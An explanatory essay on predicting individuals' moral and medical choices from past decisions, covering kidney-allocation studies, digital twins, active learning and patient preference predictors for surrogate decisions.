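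Much of the neural network's success probably comes from preferences that most people share. In a separate test, Dickerson and colleagues pooled 30 choices from each of the 132 people and predicted each person's remaining ten, without telling the programs whose choices they were. A neural network scored 76.6%, and a language model fine-tuned on the pooled choices scored 76.7%. Knowing the individual therefore added about six percentage points for the neural network and nothing for the decision tree, which scored 77.6% on the pooled data. This comparison is rough because the choices to be predicted differed between the two tests. No method could reach 100%, since people do not always repeat their own answers to contested kidney pairs.

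Every new choice in these tests had the same three features as the old ones. The results show that a computer can learn how someone weighs a patient's age against their drinking, but they don't show how that person would choose if a patient's criminal record were also a factor.

### Letting people correct the inferences

Everyday dilemmas don't come with a list of three features. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) gives the example of a student who picks Brown University over Penn State. People assume that the student wanted small classes, not a university earlier in the alphabet, but a statistical model may treat the two explanations as equally plausible. In the paper's data, 4,096 numbers represent each option, and 20 choices cannot determine a separate weight for every number.

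To address this, the researchers had a language model write reasons people might give for choosing either option, then condense them into ten named dimensions, such as moral integrity, social harmony and privacy. They estimated each person's weights on these dimensions alone. They had 450 people make 20 choices each about everyday dilemmas, and predicted each choice from that person's other 19. The named dimensions raised accuracy by 8.1 percentage points over ten random directions through the same numbers.

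Two thirds of the participants also saw what the model inferred from each choice, in statements such as "You prioritize moral integrity". Some could confirm or delete each statement, which raised accuracy by a further 4.5 points. Others could change its strength on a five-level scale, which added 2.3 points. These gains depend on how heavily the model weighs the corrections against the choices. At the settings the researchers used during the experiment, the gains were only 1.8 and 1.1 points, and the 1.1-point gain was too small to distinguish from zero. The corrections helped most when the model had seen few choices.

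In a parallel experiment on films, participants who could confirm or delete inferences about their taste clearly preferred the corrected summary, but the corrections did not improve predictions of which films they would choose. A person's approval of a summary is therefore not enough to show that it predicts their choices. People may approve of a description because it is flattering or because it captures what they would like to enjoy. Wojtowicz and colleagues did not test whether weights from one domain predict choices in another.

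Morlat, Nahon and colleagues (2025), in *Morality is Contextual*, address a different difficulty: the same act can be acceptable in one context and wrong in another. They asked 101 people to blame, support or stay neutral about six acts, including stealing and euthanasia, with 50 scenarios for each act. A program grouped the scenarios by how people's answers were divided, then learned which details were typical of each group. In one scenario, a farmer shoots a stranger who is walking towards his barn late at night. About 59% of respondents supported the farmer, and the program correctly placed the case in a group with about that level of support. However, it relied partly on the detail "armed attacker", although the scenario doesn't say the stranger has a weapon.

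The method matched the majority's verdict in about 60% of scenarios. Language models that answered directly matched it in about 30%, which is no better than guessing among three possible answers. But the method predicts the majority's verdict rather than a particular person's. It also learns the groups for each act separately, so it cannot show whether someone's views on lying predict their views on theft.

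### From an interview to a game for money

Simulations of individual people come closest to a test across domains. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their lives and opinions. The participants also answered surveys and played five economic games for real money. In the latest version of the study, the researchers gave Claude Opus 5.5 this material for each person, leaving out the person's answer to each target question, and asked the model to imitate that person.

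| | Survey answers correct | Average error in economic games |
|---|---|---|
| Most common answer in the sample | 59.3% | – |
| Simulation from demographics | 60.4% | 0.27 |
| Simulation from interview and surveys | 72.8% | 0.29 |
| The same people two weeks later | 79.5% | 0.21 |

On the survey, the richer simulation closed two thirds of the gap in accuracy between guessing the most common answer and people reproducing their own answers. The questions covered politics, religion, family and trust in institutions, so what people say about one part of life helps predict their opinions on others. It did not help predict what they did with money in the games, where two hours of conversation and a long survey did no better than a few demographic facts. The games did leave less room for improvement, because people's choices changed so much in two weeks that predicting the second round from a perfect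 record of the first would still have left an error of 0.21. The simulated people also stayed too close to the choice that earned the most.

Other studies use "digital twins", which are language models that imitate particular people. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) reports that twins given more than 500 of a person's answers predicted new answers with 71.7% accuracy, or about 88% of the accuracy with which people reproduced their own. Such figures can overstate how well the method works. In *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), twins built from rich personal data scored 0.748 on a measure that gives credit for near misses, but random answers scored 0.629. The twins did not do significantly better than simulations that had only demographic information.

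*From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) suggests that the main difficulty is knowing which past answers matter for a new question, rather than the amount of information. This is the problem of finding the abstract features that two situations share. None of these studies trained a model on a person's answers to sacrificial dilemmas and then predicted that person's donations or honesty, so nobody yet knows how accurate such a prediction would be.

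### Two weightings that fit the same past

More data of the same kind may not help. Suppose Grace, while healthy, has said whether she would accept life-prolonging treatment in three imagined illnesses. Two weightings of her values both give refusing treatment a value of 0 and add 0.2 for each year of life gained by treatment. Weighting A subtracts 3 if she can no longer live independently and 1 if she can no longer speak. Weighting B subtracts 1 for lost independence and 3 for lost speech.

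| Years gained | What she loses | Grace's choice | Value under A | Value under B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Nothing | Accept | 2 | 2 |
| 10 | Independence and speech | Refuse | −2 | −2 |
| 25 | Independence and speech | Accept | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | Independence only | New case | −1 | 1 |

Both weightings fit everything Grace has said. In the new case, the logistic rule predicts a 27% chance that she accepts treatment under A and a 73% chance under B. Her earlier questions always combined the two losses, so asking any number of similar questions would not resolve the disagreement.

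Her doctors could separate the losses by asking whether she would accept ten more years in which she lived independently but could not speak. A predicts a 73% chance that she would accept, and B predicts a 27% chance. If the two weightings were equally plausible beforehand, her answer would make one of them about 2.7 times as likely as the other.

It would be better to ask her to choose between two treatments that add equal years, where she would lose her independence with one and her speech with the other. The chance that she would choose to keep her independence is 88% under weighting A and 12% under weighting B, so her answer would make one weighting about 7.4 times as likely as the other. If she chooses to keep her independence, her predicted chance of accepting treatment in the new case falls from 50% to 32%.

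Active learning automates this choice of questions. After each answer, an algorithm updates its estimate of the person's preferences and picks the next question that should improve that estimate most. Keswani and colleagues tested two versions. One picks the pair of options that the current estimate puts closest to a tie. The other, a Bayesian method, picks the question whose predicted answer varies most across the preferences that are still plausible. For Grace, twenty extra years with both losses would be an exact tie under A and under B, so the first method might pick that question, even though her answer wouldn't show which loss she minds more.

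The researchers simulated people with known preferences, asked each up to 50 questions and checked the predictions on 1,000 new comparisons. When preferences were stable and fitted the model, both methods of choosing questions learned faster than random questioning. But some simulated people changed how much weight they gave each feature partway through, for example by dropping every feature except the most important one. With five features, the Bayesian method often recovered and overtook random questioning. With ten features and a change after 20 or 30 questions, both methods often did no better than random questioning, and sometimes did worse, because the choice of questions still depended on answers that no longer applied.

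The advantage also shrank when the algorithm's model of how people choose was wrong. In some simulations, people gave one feature more weight when another was present. In others, they used a feature that was missing from the algorithm's list. If Grace's main concern is the burden on her daughter, an algorithm that includes only years, speech and independence will keep refining questions about the wrong features. Wavering between nearly equal options reduced the advantage less, and the Bayesian method still beat random questioning. It mostly lost its advantage when the weights varied from one question to the next.

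A cautious interviewer would therefore mix in some random questions, which can expose the model's errors in parts of the domain that the algorithm would have ignored. The interviewer would also repeat a few old questions on another day to check whether preferences have shifted.

### Choices, weights or considered values?

Even with better questions, someone would still have to choose what an extrapolation should aim at. Hospitals face this choice when patients can no longer decide for themselves. About a quarter to a third of adults in hospital lack the capacity to make key decisions when they are due, according to *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*. In many places, relatives or other surrogates must then follow a principle called substituted judgment. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* divides this principle into the factual question of what the patient would have decided if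 able and the moral claim that others should act on the answer.

*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* describes S, a married 26-year-old woman who suffers severe brain damage after a cardiac arrest. Six months later, she is in a persistent vegetative state and depends on artificial feeding. She left no instructions, and her husband and parents strongly disagree about whether she would have wanted the feeding to continue.

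One proposal is to predict an incapacitated patient's choice from other people's choices. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* describes a database that would show families, for example, that 90% of similar people would want a breathing tube in the patient's situation. The prediction could inform the surrogates or, more radically, replace them. A major advantage of this approach is that researchers can test the predictions against the answers of people who still have capacity. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* cites a systematic review in which human surrogates were wrong in about a third of cases, so the predictions would not need to be very accurate to match them.

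A perfect prediction of S's choice would include her mistakes. If she would have accepted feeding when a doctor called it "food and water" but refused it when the doctor called it "a tube", there is no single answer to what she would have chosen. Whoever picked the wording would in effect make the decision. Another weakness of the database is that S may belong to the 10% who differ from people like her.

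Feature weights could explain a choice as well as predict it. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* notes that there is often no medically superior option, so the right treatment depends on how the patient would weigh the risks, benefits and outcomes. *Can an Algorithm be My Healthcare Proxy?* (2020) describes a hypothetical application, CareDecider, that learns these weights from data about the patient's decisions and could use active learning to choose further questions. S's husband and parents could look at the weights, say which ones they recognise, and remove the influence of any feature that S had said should not matter.

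However, S's past may be like Grace's. Few healthy 26-year-olds have made a choice that shows how much they value being alive apart from being conscious. Without one, her record could fit both weightings that favor the feeding tube and weightings that oppose it. *Can an Algorithm be My Healthcare Proxy?* itself warns that CareDecider might make decisions that the patient never considered. Weights can also change with the setting, as they did in the war dilemma when the soldiers had volunteered.

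The third possibility is to ask what S would endorse if she knew the facts, had time to think and had heard the arguments on each side. This arguably best respects her values rather than her passing reactions, because it leaves out influences she would disown. It is also the hardest answer to check, because nobody can watch S reflect and reflective equilibrium allows more than one answer. Whoever decides which arguments the imagined S hears, and when she has thought enough, could lead her to their own conclusion without noticing.

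For someone like Grace, who can still answer, the three can work together. Weights suggest what she would choose in a new case, her answers test the weights, and she can reject an inference she finds foreign. The film experiment is a reason to keep checking her choices even after she has approved the summary. S can neither answer nor reject an inference, so the most defensible use of an ideal of reflection is to correct a prediction only for influences she disowned while she was well.

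Some people reject the aim of predicting what a patient would choose. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports interviews with 26 people who had made decisions for a patient. Twenty-one supported the idea of predictors, but the other five said they would not use one because they had decided by what was best for the patient rather than by what the patient would have chosen. Many of the 26 also thought that surrogates should determine how the decision is made, and some feared that hospitals would use predictions to deny expensive care. A patient might agree that the choice should be left to the surrogate. If S had wanted her husband to decide, even against her own preference about feeding, an algorithm that predicted only that preference would have missed the value that mattered most to her.

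### When to ask and when to admit uncertainty

When plausible weightings give different answers for the case at hand, as A and B do for Grace's, that is a good reason to ask the person. If every weighting that fits her past choices gives the same answer, another question will rarely change the decision. But that agreement is weak evidence when the new case has a feature that didn't vary across the earlier ones, because all the weightings may then be wrong in the same way. Permanent unconsciousness would be such a feature for Grace, and her doctors should ask about it directly while they can. For a decision this serious, they should also ask again on another day and in different words, because a single answer may depend on the wording or the previous question.

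Averaging A and B gives Grace a 50% chance of accepting treatment, which makes her sound indifferent. If she cannot answer for herself, it would be more informative to tell her family that the chance is about 27% if she cares more about independence and 73% if she cares more about speech, because they may remember something that shows which matters more to her.

Computers cannot yet reliably predict when people will hesitate. In one version of the kidney task, people could choose to flip a coin. Dickerson and colleagues fine-tuned language models on these answers, but in more than 60% of the cases where the models predicted a coin flip, the person had made a firm choice. The models also missed more than three quarters of the cases in which the person had chosen the coin. Researchers therefore need to test a system's stated uncertainty against people's actual hesitation, as well as testing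 its predictions against their choices.

Accuracy may also differ from person to person. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) found that some value priorities stayed less well aligned than others even after personalisation, so an average score could mislead the people whose values are hardest to capture. According to the paper, a profile good enough to tailor advice to a person's values would also help anyone trying to persuade them. Asking someone more questions therefore makes their profile more dangerous as well as more accurate, which is a reason to get their consent before building it and to limit who can use it.
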